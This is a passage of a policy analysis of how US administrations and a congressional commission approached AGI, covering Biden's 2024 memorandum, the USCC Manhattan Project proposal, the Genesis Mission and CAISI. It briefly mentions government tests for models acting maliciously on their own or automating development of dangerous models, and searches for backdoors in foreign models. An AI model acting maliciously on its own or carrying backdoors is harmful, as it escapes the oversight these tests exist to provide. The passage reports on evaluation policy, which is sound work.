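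The memorandum's public text does not mention "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence". CSIS still regarded the memorandum as a landmark because, unlike the order, it concentrated on frontier models and mostly ignored older uses of AI such as face recognition. Officials told CSIS that early Cold War strategy papers had inspired them. CSIS gave the example of NSC-68, the 1950 paper that recommended a massive military build-up after the Soviet Union acquired the bomb, but called the comparison imperfect because the memorandum did not propose a build-up. The memorandum also did not name China, although China was clearly the main competitor the administration had in mind.

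### Tasks and deadlines

A senior official quoted by CSIS called the memorandum a "formal charter" for AISI. The memorandum made the institute the main point of contact for companies on testing frontier models, and gave it responsibility for cyber, biological and chemical risks and the risk of models acting on their own. The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, kept responsibility for nuclear risks, and the National Security Agency (NSA) took on classified testing of models' ability to help with cyberattacks.

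| Body | Task | Days | Due date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officers of 11 agencies | Form a group to coordinate AI in national security systems | 45 | 8 December 2024 |
| White House security staff and the Director of National Intelligence's office | Review whether intelligence priorities covered threats to American AI | 90 | 22 January 2025 |
| NSA | Develop rapid classified tests for cyberattack abilities | 120 | 21 February 2025 |
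| Energy Department | Seek to develop rapid tests for nuclear and radiological risks | 120 | 21 February 2025 |
| AISI | Try to test at least two frontier models before release, and issue testing guidance to developers | 180 | 22 April 2025 |
| Energy Department | Complete a first nuclear evaluation of a frontier model | 180 | 22 April 2025 |
| Director of National Intelligence's office | Identify critical points in the AI supply chain and how foreign states might attack them | 180 | 22 April 2025 |
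| Energy and Homeland Security Departments and AISI | Plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats | 210 | 22 May 2025 |
| AISI and Energy Department | Send the president their first yearly reports on model tests | 270 | 21 July 2025 |

Biden's term ended 88 days after he signed the memorandum. Only the first deadline in the table fell before then, and the intelligence review came due two days after his successor took office. The election was still twelve days away when Biden signed, and his officials may have expected a Harris administration to carry on their work. Instead, the remaining deadlines fell to an administration that had not agreed to them.

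AISI had to test models for abilities related to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical weapons. It also had to test whether a model could act maliciously on its own and whether it could automate the development of other models with such dangerous abilities. The last item comes close to the feedback loop in AI research, although it concerns only models with dangerous abilities. It suggests that some of the drafters knew the argument behind the loop, even if they kept it out of the statement of policy.

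The institute was also to find ways of measuring general reasoning, mathematics and coding, which would have helped officials notice a rapid approach to AGI. But the public text did not require the institute or anyone else to estimate when AGI might arrive. The National Economic Council had 180 days to assess American companies' competitive advantage in AI, covering chips, capital, workers and electricity, which was useful but the kind of assessment officials could make of any industry.

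The testing was voluntary. AISI's tests before release were "subject to private sector cooperation", and the Energy Department's 30-day limit for evaluating a model began only once it had received the model. If AISI or another agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would send the developer the finding and recommendations, and the memorandum provides nothing stronger. Since companies would normally offer a model for testing shortly before releasing it, the arrangement did little about models that companies did not release, which were covered only by the reports under the 2023 order.

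### Spies and the classified annex

The memorandum went further on espionage. Biden wrote that foreign states "almost certainly" aimed to obtain American AI advances and use them for their own security. He also introduced a category, "critical technical artifacts", for information that would make a model much cheaper for others to recreate or use. It included model weights, which the 2021 commission's executive summary had not mentioned. He directed the committee that reviews foreign investments to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to these artifacts or to training methods.

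CSIS explained that the country would gain little from spending tens or hundreds of billions of dollars on frontier models if China could steal them cheaply. It gave the example of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. In 2022, criminals who were not even working for a state breached the company and stole design information, source code and the credentials of more than 71,000 employees.

Officials described these measures in stronger terms than the public text supports. According to the fact sheet, the memorandum made collecting intelligence on competitors' operations against the AI sector "a top-tier intelligence priority" and directed agencies to give developers timely warnings. But the memorandum's public text, released the same day, directs officials to review the intelligence priorities and make recommendations within 90 days, and it promises companies "appropriate" assistance where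 necessary. The classified annex may explain the difference. Biden said it dealt with sensitive matters including adversaries' use of AI, and officials had presumably read it when they wrote the fact sheet. So the government may have done more about espionage than the public can confirm.

The public text of the 2023 order and the 2024 memorandum set no security standard for the companies. The order required them to describe how they protected their model weights, and the memorandum offered them help, but each company decided how much protection was enough. The government did not vet employees or require anyone to work at a secure site.

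Other parts of the memorandum favoured openness over secrecy. Biden declared it a national security priority to bring highly skilled foreigners to the United States, and asked officials to consider narrowing the criteria that trigger extra security checks on visa applicants working with sensitive technologies. He wanted the National Science Foundation to share computing power with universities and trusted foreign collaborators, and the Pentagon to explore developing AI jointly with allies. None of this proves that he underrated AGI. The Manhattan Project also relied on foreign scientists, though they worked under military secrecy, while the memorandum tried to keep an open research economy ahead of its rivals.

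### What the companion framework prohibited

On the same day, the White House published a companion document, the Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security. It applied to all AI that agencies used for national security, frontier or otherwise. It barred agencies from removing the human from actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons, and from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. CSIS notes that the framework deferred to an existing Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons.

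The framework required safeguards such as testing, staff training and continued monitoring for "high-impact" uses, which were risky but permitted. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these safeguards in some cases, such as when they would seriously impede critical operations or cause exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer could not delegate this power and had to review all waivers every year. Officials could amend the framework more easily than the memorandum, which let them adjust the rules as AI changed.

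The nuclear prohibition matched what the 2021 commission had recommended. It is the clearest restriction in any of these documents, but it applied only to the government's use of AI. The framework did not require companies to get permission to train or sell AI systems.

### Sullivan's two possible futures

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, launched the memorandum in a speech to students at the National War College. He said AI differed from earlier technologies such as electricity, nuclear weapons and the internet in that it was advancing faster, its future was more uncertain, and private companies were leading its development (Sullivan 2024, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*).

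Sullivan's discussion of uncertainty comes closer to AGI than anything in the memorandum. He said the scientists, executives and civil society advocates he had met over four years disagreed about what to expect next. Some experts thought that AI's abilities would continue to grow exponentially, "building on themselves", perhaps "well within this decade". If they were right, he said, the world could be on the cusp of one of the greatest technological shifts in history. Others thought progress had stalled or soon would, and that the important work was applying existing AI.

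Sullivan did not say which group he believed. He said he had to prepare the government for every scenario in 2025, 2027, 2030 and beyond. That is sensible when the experts disagree, but the two futures call for different preparations. If AI progress levels off, the country that applies AI best wins, whereas if progress builds on itself, the quality of the best system and the security of its weights matter most. Most of what Sullivan asked of his audience fits the first future better. His main fear was that the United States would have the best models and still lose because its rivals deployed theirs faster.

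Sullivan said the country risked falling behind without "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts" of new clean power within a few years. CSIS pointed out that the whole American electricity system had a capacity of about 1,250 gigawatts. Installing chatbots in government offices would not require hundreds of gigawatts, though serving a very large commercial demand might. Sullivan could not order the money for it himself. He complained that Congress had cut civilian research funding, and said he wanted to work with lawmakers to pay for what the memorandum required.

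### Buchanan's claim that officials expected AGI

In March 2025, six weeks after the administration ended, its former AI adviser Ben Buchanan gave the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein an interview titled *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*. Buchanan said that the administration had been "building a foundation for something that was coming", which would not arrive during its time in office and which the next team would have to deal with. When summarising the conversation, Klein described it as two or three years away. Buchanan did not dispute this in his reply and said that one could see the technology "coming pretty soon".

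Klein, frustrated, asked why the administration had done so little if the most transformative technology in human history was so close. By his account, everything was voluntary and the administration had asked companies only for safety data. Buchanan answered that officials should understand what they are doing before they act, and that expecting the technology soon was consistent with not having a "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. He made an exception for chip export controls, which he thought were worth having early because they bought time. The administration had also created institutions such as AISI so that whoever succeeded it could manage the technology.

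Klein was right on the general point but slightly unfair about the voluntary measures, since the 2023 order required companies to report and the export controls bound chip sellers. By 20 January 2025, the administration had compulsory reports with no permanent regulation behind them, and an institute that had tested models with their developers' permission. The memorandum's most important deadlines had not yet passed. The administration had also begun to use frontier models itself. Dean Ball, who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, recalls in Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* that the Pentagon signed a contract with Anthropic in June 2024 to use Claude in classified settings. In that contract, the Pentagon accepted restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for weapons that kill without human intervention.

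Officials who expected AGI but were unsure of the date could reasonably have hesitated to take over an industry. Some readers of the interview nevertheless concluded that the government could not have understood what was at stake. A commenter on a forum post about it argued that anybody who took the AI companies' own statements seriously would have nationalised or banned AGI development, so measured preparation proved that officials did not. But Roosevelt took Einstein's warning seriously in October 1939, and the government still spent very little on the atomic bomb for two years because it did not know whether one would work.

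The lack of easy preparations is harder to defend. These could have included an official estimate of when AGI would arrive, an instruction to some agency to work out what a six-month Chinese lead would mean, or a plan for the day a company announced that its AI could do its own research. The uranium committee at least had to find out whether an atomic bomb was feasible, but nobody on the public record had been asked the equivalent question about AGI. Buchanan's appeal to humility explains why the administration did not impose controls, but not why nobody had this assignment. Somebody may have had it in secret.

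Buchanan's own conviction seems real. In *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk interview recorded in late 2025, he said that between 2018 and 2020 he had become convinced that AI would matter fundamentally for international affairs and that computing power was central to it. The scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers add compute and data, had persuaded him. He entered the White House in 2021 with these ideas but could not prove them to anyone. People tend to remember their correct guesses, and his were about AI and compute, not specifically about AGI, but they are consistent with the memorandum's confidence that progress would continue.

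The title of the Klein interview therefore overstates what the government knew. At least one senior adviser expected something like AGI within a few years, and the national security adviser treated it as one of two serious possibilities. Another commenter argued that "the government" is too diffuse to know anything so complicated, since some teams inside it may understand while others have no idea where to begin. It was also far from certain that AGI was near. In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies' claims, replied that Klein was far too sure AGI was imminent, though he agreed that it would matter a great deal when it came. If Marcus was right about the timing, the administration's modest measures were about right for what officials could know in 2024.

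### What the next president kept

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, through Executive Order 14148, as Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* records. The revocation ended the instruction to require reports from developers. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told his advisers on science, AI and national security to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, according to the Federal Register (2025).

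Revoking the 2023 order did not automatically cancel the memorandum, which was a separate document. But Biden had issued the memorandum on instructions from that order, so it was subject to the review. Executive Order 14148 also required the national security adviser to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind. Neither that order nor the one that set up the review withdrew the memorandum by name. Without the 2023 order's reporting rules, what was left of the memorandum's approach to developers depended on their cooperation.

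AISI outlasted the order because Commerce had set it up as a separate office, and it kept its agreements with the companies until the department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Biden's order of 14 January 2025 on AI infrastructure, which offered federal land for large data centres, also survived Trump's first day in office, but he revoked it that July. Buchanan had hoped to leave a foundation, but the only legal duty on developers ended within hours of Trump taking office, and the parts that lasted longest were an office and some voluntary agreements.

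### Where the two documents fall on the scale

Strictly, neither document reached even "mention", the first of the six steps, because a reader who had never heard of AGI would not learn about it from either. The order's rules on biological weapons, cyberattacks and deception make sense for slightly improved versions of the chatbots of 2023. The memorandum comes closer, since it refers to more powerful and general-purpose AI and includes a test for models that develop other models. Sullivan's speech, which was not binding, does reach that step, because it describes systems that build on themselves to produce a historic shift, and those are clearly not today's products.

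The memorandum began several of the later steps for frontier models but completed none for AGI. AISI came closest to being an assigned office, but it could test only what companies offered it, so it could hardly be held responsible if AGI took the government by surprise. The yearly reports to the president would have described the dangers of individual models, but not assessed AGI's effect on the balance of power. There was no dedicated money, since agencies were to carry out the memorandum "subject to the availability of appropriations". Making foreign theft an intelligence priority was a start on protection, though companies still decided how to guard their weights. Neither document gave officials any control over what developers built or released.

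## Why did a congressional commission call for a Manhattan Project for AGI, and what followed?

On 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) made its first recommendation to Congress that year a programme to develop AGI, funded by Congress and modelled on the Manhattan Project. Less than four weeks earlier, Biden had signed a memorandum on frontier AI that did not mention AGI. Congress did not create the programme, and the commission's next two reports prioritised other issues. A year after the recommendation, the Trump administration compared its Genesis Mission, a plan to speed up scientific research with AI, to the Manhattan Project.

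### A commission that watches China

Congress created USCC in October 2000, while debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization. According to USCC's *Recommendations*, the commission must report every year on how trade with China affects national security, and may recommend laws and administrative action. The party leaders in the House and Senate choose its twelve members. One of them, Michael Kuiken, spent two decades working in Congress before Senator Chuck Schumer appointed him. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, an interview with two commissioners, Kuiken said that people in Congress had to deal with immediate problems, the "alligators closest to the boat", whereas the commission looked further ahead. Its members could therefore propose something as large as an AGI project without having to find the money.

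The commission is advisory and its recommendations are not binding, but press coverage in 2024 blurred this. The Decoder's headline, *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, attributed the plan to Congress, though no member of Congress had voted on it.

### What the commissioners asked for

MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, counted 32 recommendations in the 2024 report, six of them mainly about competition in emerging technology. The one on AGI came first. The commissioners asked Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. They also proposed two specific measures:

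- Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the money to pay for them.
- The defence secretary would give items in the "AI ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority the Pentagon can assign.

Multiyear contracts matter because Congress normally provides money one year at a time. A company that has to build a power supply and a data centre before it can train a model would want a longer commitment.

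The DX rating comes from the priority system under the Defense Production Act. Suppliers must fill DX orders first, then orders with the ordinary defence rating, DO, and then commercial orders. The Pentagon keeps DX for a handful of programmes, such as the Columbia-class ballistic missile submarine. For AI, the rating would have helped most with data centre goods that other buyers also need, such as transformers and gas turbines. It would have helped less with the most advanced AI chips, since AI companies were already buying nearly all of them. To use the rating for those chips, officials would have had to decide which AI company to serve first, and the commissioners did not say how to choose.

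Their definition of AGI was another problem. They described it as systems that equal or exceed human abilities "across all cognitive domains" and would also outdo the sharpest human minds at every task. A system as good as an ordinary professional at everything would meet the first half of this definition but not the second, which is closer to what researchers call superintelligence. An official paying companies to reach AGI would need to know which standard applied.

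The commissioners set no budget or date and named no agency to run the programme. Tong's Reuters report from the day of the release, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, noted that they stressed public-private partnerships but offered no specific investment strategy. Commissioner Jacob Helberg suggested to Reuters that such a partnership might, for example, speed up permits for data centres. Faster permits would have helped the companies, but they are a very small part of what "Manhattan Project" implies.

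### Was China racing to AGI?

The word "racing" in the recommendation implied that a rival was also pursuing AGI. Helberg, who was then also an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" and that Americans had to take this extremely seriously. He added that the countries first to exploit rapid technological change had often shifted the global balance of power.

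In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely examined the report on the day it appeared, looking for evidence of Helberg's claim. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI in its 793 pages, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. On China's intentions, he found little beyond summaries of its wish for an AI industry that could withstand American restrictions. The Decoder quotes the commission's judgement that the two countries were "neck and neck" in critical technologies, with the leader varying from one technology to the next. China could have been that competitive without any interest in AGI.

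Lovely then examined the Chinese government's AI plan of July 2017, the document that American officials cite most often. The plan sets the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. But its target for the size of the industry was 1 trillion yuan, which Lovely puts at about $190 billion in current dollars, and a commercial forecast he cites expected China's AI market to reach $155 billion by then. A government that expected AGI by 2030 would presumably have set a higher target.

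One weakness in Lovely's case is that the plan dates from 2017, before anyone had built a modern large language model, so it cannot show what Chinese leaders wanted in 2024. Lovely did not claim that China was definitely not trying to build AGI. He asked why the report didn't include evidence that it was, if such evidence existed.

Later research mostly supports him on the aims of the Chinese state. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) found that AI policy debate in Beijing was less abstract than Washington's talk of a "race to AGI" and concentrated on economic and industrial uses. The Chinese fund for AI start-ups that RAND describes held $8.2 billion, at a time when OpenAI and its partners were planning to spend between $100 billion and $500 billion on data centres. In April 2026 the Brookings researcher Kyle Chan told a House committee that achieving AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers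 (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). American intelligence agencies took China's ambitions more seriously, but they too described a different goal. In March 2026 they assessed that Beijing aimed to displace the United States as the global leader in AI by 2030 (The Cipher Brief, *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, 2026), which a country could do without AGI by selling the most robots and running the best ports.

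Helberg's claim holds up better for Chinese companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, had said in interviews before the commission reported that AGI was his company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive said the same of his in 2025. David Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, argues that market competition has driven China's rise in AI as much as state direction has. On this evidence, the race to AGI was between American and Chinese companies, not their governments. That weakens the commission's recommendation, because a state project is an odd response to a foreign start-up unless the foreign state is likely to take the start-up over. The commissioners could have argued that Beijing would take over such companies once AGI looked close. That fear is reasonable, and Beijing has the legal powers to do it, but Helberg made a stronger claim and offered nothing to support it.

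Helberg's historical argument is also weaker than it looks. It concerns the first country to *exploit* a technology, and a country can do that by using the technology widely, as Britain did with steam, without building the single best system. To justify a Manhattan Project, he needed the argument that AGI would be decisive in itself.

That argument would not have depended on China. If the first owner of AGI could dominate everyone else, the United States might want to be first whatever Beijing was doing. Lovely's findings do not weaken it, but it raises the question of whether declaring an American race would prompt China to start one, which is the worry in his title. The original Manhattan Project is not a reassuring precedent. Fear of a German bomb drove it, but in late 1944, when the United States was months from having its own bomb, American investigators following the Allied armies concluded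 that Germany had none and was not close to one.

Dean Ball, the former Trump White House adviser, has argued in general that advanced AI should stay in private hands and that state power over its developers is itself a danger. He would have little to object to in the commission's literal text, since companies would have signed contracts and kept their models. His objection applies more strongly to what the programme would probably have become. A company that depends on the government for years of revenue, and on a government priority rating for its supplies, is in a weak position to refuse the government's terms.

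Lovely was right that the commissioners had not shown that China was racing to build AGI. This should have mattered to them, because they had access to people who could have looked into it. They could have asked Congress to order an intelligence assessment of China's work on AGI before recommending that it fund a US program.

### How much of a Manhattan Project was it?

The proposal resembled the wartime project in its urgency, its use of private contractors and its claim on scarce supplies. In September 1942 General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who had just taken command, obtained the authority to use AAA, then the highest priority rating. The DX rating is its modern equivalent. In most other respects, the commissioners left out what made the Manhattan Project distinctive.

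| | Manhattan Project | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The government owned the plants and hired firms such as DuPont to build and run them | Not specified, with contracts for existing companies |
| Command | One Army general | Nobody named |
| Money | More than $2 billion in the end | No sum |
| Supplies | AAA rating | DX rating |
| Secrecy | Closed sites, vetted staff, each worker told only what the job required | No provision |
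| Proof of success | A test explosion in July 1945 | A system better than the best people at every task, with no test proposed |

Secrecy is the most serious omission. The commissioners wanted to win a race against a country with a large and capable espionage service. A government that regarded AGI as a decisive strategic asset would have paid for security before a larger data centre, or at least at the same time.

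It is less clear what the government would own. The commissioners wrote of "acquiring" AGI, which suggests that the government would own something. But in 2024 companies were building AI for their customers with private money, so federal contracts might have paid for work that was going to happen anyway. The Army did not have this problem with its uranium plants, because nobody else wanted to build them.

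### Private advice and a warning from Schmidt

In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project, Eric Schmidt's private successor to the AI commission he had chaired, published a memo urging the incoming president to prepare for AGI. The memo had no official standing, but it marked a change of view. In 2021 the commission had described more general AI as "decades away", and its successor now thought a president needed advice on AGI in his first weeks.

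Schmidt took AGI seriously but did not support a crash programme to build it. In March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They argued that a Manhattan Project for AGI assumes that rivals will do nothing while the United States builds a weapon that would put them at its mercy. In their view, China would see the data centres from space, because a project of that size could not be hidden as Los Alamos was. It could respond by stealing the models, sabotaging the training runs through cyberattacks or, in the worst case, bombing the buildings.

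This objection is strongest for people who accept the commission's premise that AGI would be decisive. Only a decisive technology would give China reason to risk a war, and a public programme would give it years of warning. Supporters could answer that companies were building the same data centres in full view anyway, and that a state project would at least defend them. That is a fair reply, but it is a reason to protect the data centres, which the commissioners had not proposed.

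### What Congress did

The commissioners kept pressing for the plan for a while. In February 2025 Kuiken and Randall Schriver, by then the vice chair, discussed it in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). Axios described a broad desire in both parties to beat China, and a Congress and administration that wanted little regulation of AI. Light regulation suits a government that trusts its companies to win, but it does not fit easily with a state programme, and private money was already arriving without one.

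Congress passed its yearly defence policy act in December 2024, a month after the report, without an AGI programme in it. The next year's act told the Pentagon to set up a committee to study AGI, not a programme to build it. No law had created the commission's project by the end of 2026, and by then members of Congress had turned to other AI issues. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the main open questions after the Democrats won both houses as investigations of AI companies, stricter controls on chip sales and whether the House should have a select panel on AI. These are plans to supervise the existing industry, and the roundup mentions no effort to start a competing government project.

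It is hard to say how much the lack of evidence about China contributed to the proposal's failure. Congress ignores most of the commission's recommendations, and one without a dollar amount, an agency or a draft bill gives a committee little to work with. The simplest explanation is that no powerful member championed it.

### The 2025 and 2026 reports

The commission sent Congress its next report, USCC's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025), on 18 November 2025. In the covering letter, the commissioners described a broad consensus between the parties on its contents. None of the nine key recommendations that the commissioners made public called for an AGI project. They dealt with sanctions enforcement, drug ingredients, biotechnology, power grids, chip exports, quantum computing, space, scam centres and Taiwan.

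The most revealing of these recommendations is on quantum computing. The commissioners asked Congress to adopt a national goal called "Quantum First" by 2030. They warned that being first "could yield irreversible strategic consequences", because a powerful quantum computer could break much of the encryption on which governments and banks rely. A year after the commission's AGI recommendation, they were describing a different technology as a decisive strategic asset. They also wrote that, for the purposes of the recommendation, they presumed China was racing to build such a computer and probably hiding its most advanced work. They at least presented this race as an assumption, whereas in 2024 Helberg had presented the Chinese race to AGI as a fact.

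The 2025 recommendation on chips also suggests that AGI was not the commission's main concern. The commissioners wanted the most advanced exportable chips to stay in data centres from which foreign customers, including some in China, would rent computing power. Officials could check who the customers were and cut them off. But a Chinese company can train a model on rented chips, so someone who expected the best model to decide the balance of power would hesitate to rent to it at all. The plan makes more sense if the danger lies in particular military users and the loss of the hardware.

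The tenth key recommendation is in a classified annex, and the public list describes it only as concerning competition with China in advanced technology. USCC's *Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2025) reports that executive agencies and the intelligence services had given the commissioners classified briefings. The annex might contain a new version of the AGI plan, or something about chip factories. The public part of the report shows only that the commissioners no longer argued for the plan openly.

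A commission research paper of March 2026, USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), repeats the 2024 definition of AGI in a short guide to AI concepts, but its argument is about factories. Chinese companies release open models, which anyone can download and which need less computing power to use. Manufacturers adopt them and collect industrial data, which makes the next applications better. *Two Loops* concludes that this could give China an advantage even if controls on the computing power used for training succeed. If that is right, the country with the best model could still lose, which is close to the opposite of the reasoning behind a race to AGI.

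USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, continues in the same direction. Its contents page lists ten chapters, including one on data and one on China's attempt to control every layer of AI "from Wafer to Weights". According to Radio Free Asia's Chinese-language summary, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the commissioners made 30 recommendations. They wanted independent security reviews and time-limited permits for Chinese open models in critical infrastructure, national security work and systems holding sensitive personal data. They also wanted exporters of advanced chips to certify that sales to China would not use up manufacturing capacity that American AI companies needed.

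The commissioners still regarded China's military as a serious competitor in AI. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, says they found the People's Liberation Army actively seeking Nvidia's best chips, and Chinese companies accessing such chips remotely through data centres in countries such as Malaysia. Their remedy in 2026 was to keep China from catching up, whereas in 2024 it had been for the United States to reach AGI first.

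### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025, six days after the commission's second report, President Trump signed Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission*. The order calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Energy Department, which would run the mission, descends from the wartime project and still operates the laboratories at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. Its secretary, Chris Wright, had been calling AI the next Manhattan Project for months.

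The order is meant to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Federal agencies hold enormous collections of data from decades of experiments. The Energy Department is to combine these with its supercomputers, outside cloud services and automated laboratories in a system called the American Science and Security Platform. Researchers would train scientific models on the data, for example to predict how a new alloy behaves. AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, would propose hypotheses and plan experiments. Robotic laboratories would run some of these experiments, and the results would be fed back into the models. The department said it hoped to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

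The order gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors, and the department published 26 in February 2026. It also gave him until 21 August 2026, 270 days after the signing, to try to show the platform working on at least one of them. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM, directs the mission and is accountable for it, whereas the commission's AGI project had no such named person.

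The order provided no money, but the tax and spending law of July 2025 had already given the department $150 million to prepare its scientific data for AI and begin work on "self-improving" models for science and engineering. In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million for the mission's first projects, including a shared cloud for the laboratories and a consortium to build the models. In March 2026 it offered research teams a further $293 million, bringing the total of the two announcements to about $613 million. The Manhattan Project cost about fifty times as much, roughly $30 billion in today's money, though the $613 million excludes the supercomputers, for which the department had separate deals with chip companies.

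Companies joined quickly, and on 18 December 2025 the department named 24 organisations that had agreed to collaborate, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI. Most of the agreements are memoranda of understanding, which state an intention to work together without committing a company to a sum of money or a deadline. Google promised scientists at all 17 national laboratories early access to some of its research tools. Collaborating gives the companies good publicity and a route to important customers, and it takes little away from their main business of building the next general model.

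The partners include the American companies trying hardest to build AGI, which is one reason to suspect an AGI programme under another name. Another is the phrase "self-improving", which recalls the feedback loop in AI research. In the 2025 law, though, it seems to mean only that a model for materials or fusion gets better as new experimental data arrives. Agents that can form and test hypotheses would also need many of the abilities people associate with AGI, and better semiconductors would speed up AI as well as other fields.

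Even so, the Genesis Mission is not an AGI programme. The order never mentions AGI, and none of its deadlines depends on building a general system. The funding also does not count as dedicated money on the six-step scale, because it would continue if officials gave up on AGI. If anything, the case for specialised scientific models would become stronger, because no general system would be expected to replace them. The order's security rules cover the platform, its data and its users, but not the companies' own models.

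The scale of the computing supports the same conclusion. The largest machine the department had announced for its laboratories before the order, Solstice at Argonne in Illinois, was to have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Elon Musk's xAI had assembled a cluster of 100,000 somewhat older chips in Memphis in 2024. The government was therefore planning to give its scientists roughly the computing power that one private developer had owned a year earlier, which would be plenty for fusion research but far too little to get ahead of that developer.

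The laboratories would nonetheless be an obvious home for a real AGI project. They have guarded sites, staff with security clearances and long experience of keeping weapons research secret, all of which Aschenbrenner's scenario requires. They also already work with frontier models. In January 2025, ten months before the order, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists working on nuclear security. The agreement let Los Alamos use a finished model but gave it no role in building the next one.

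## What did the second Trump administration's 2025 plans say about AGI?

On 23 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which committed the government to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order does not mention AGI. Its definition of AI, taken from the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, including a spam filter. The only fault in AI systems that the order warns against is "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

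Trump gave his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser 180 days to write a plan for achieving dominance in AI. Neither the resulting document, America's AI Action Plan, nor the National Security Strategy published in December 2025 uses the term AGI. When officials did talk about AGI that year, they usually said that other people worried about it too much.

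### Vance in Paris

On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". The Washington Times (2025) quotes him as saying, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He then said it would be won by building power plants and chip factories. He also compared AI to the invention of the steam engine, as reported in *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025).

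Vance also said of AI, "It will never replace human beings." Taken literally, that rules out the main economic consequence of AGI, the replacement of a great many workers. But he said it while promising a "pro-worker growth path", so he was probably reassuring workers rather than making a forecast.

Vance took the theft of AI seriously. In the passage reproduced in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he said authoritarian regimes had stolen AI to strengthen their armies, intelligence services and surveillance, and promised to block such efforts "full stop". But the harms he listed were propaganda, censorship and the capture of foreign data, all of which are possible with fairly ordinary AI.

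Vance sounded less certain in a May 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, who asked him whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance, who said he had read the AI 2027 scenario, answered that he did not know. If the United States paused and China did not, he said, Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese AI. That answer is much closer to the idea of a decisive strategic asset than anything in the Paris speech, but it was unprepared, and the administration did not repeat it in its plans.

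### How AISI became CAISI

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute (AISI) into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that censorship and regulation had been presented as national security measures for too long. The new name dropped "safety", but much of the work continued. CAISI remained AI companies' main government contact for testing, relied on voluntary agreements with them, and still ran unclassified tests for dangers involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

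The department told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, but a risk that depends on a system nobody has built yet is hard to demonstrate. Lutnick's announcement also did not mention two tests that Biden's memorandum had asked the institute to run, which were whether models could act maliciously on their own and whether they could automate the development of other dangerous models. Those were the tests most likely to give early warning of AGI.

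The other change was that CAISI would now study foreign systems. It was to compare American and adversary AI, track how widely people used foreign models, assess the state of international competition, and look for backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system. On paper, the government now had an office that could check how good Chinese models were, which the 2024 congressional commission had lacked when it said China was racing to AGI. CAISI was also given the diplomatic job of guarding against what the department regarded as burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

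At the end of September 2025, CAISI published its evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found that they trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. This was useful evidence about the gap at the time, but officials could not learn from it whether DeepSeek would close the gap or what would happen if it did.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025, a day after the deadline. Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, signed its introduction together with David Sacks, the special adviser for AI and crypto, and Marco Rubio, who was acting national security adviser as well as secretary of state. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has three pillars:

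- Innovation covers deregulation, open models, adoption by companies and agencies, and research.
- Infrastructure covers data centres, electricity, chip factories and the electricians and technicians to build them.
- International diplomacy and security covers exports to allies, export controls against rivals, and tests of dangerous abilities.

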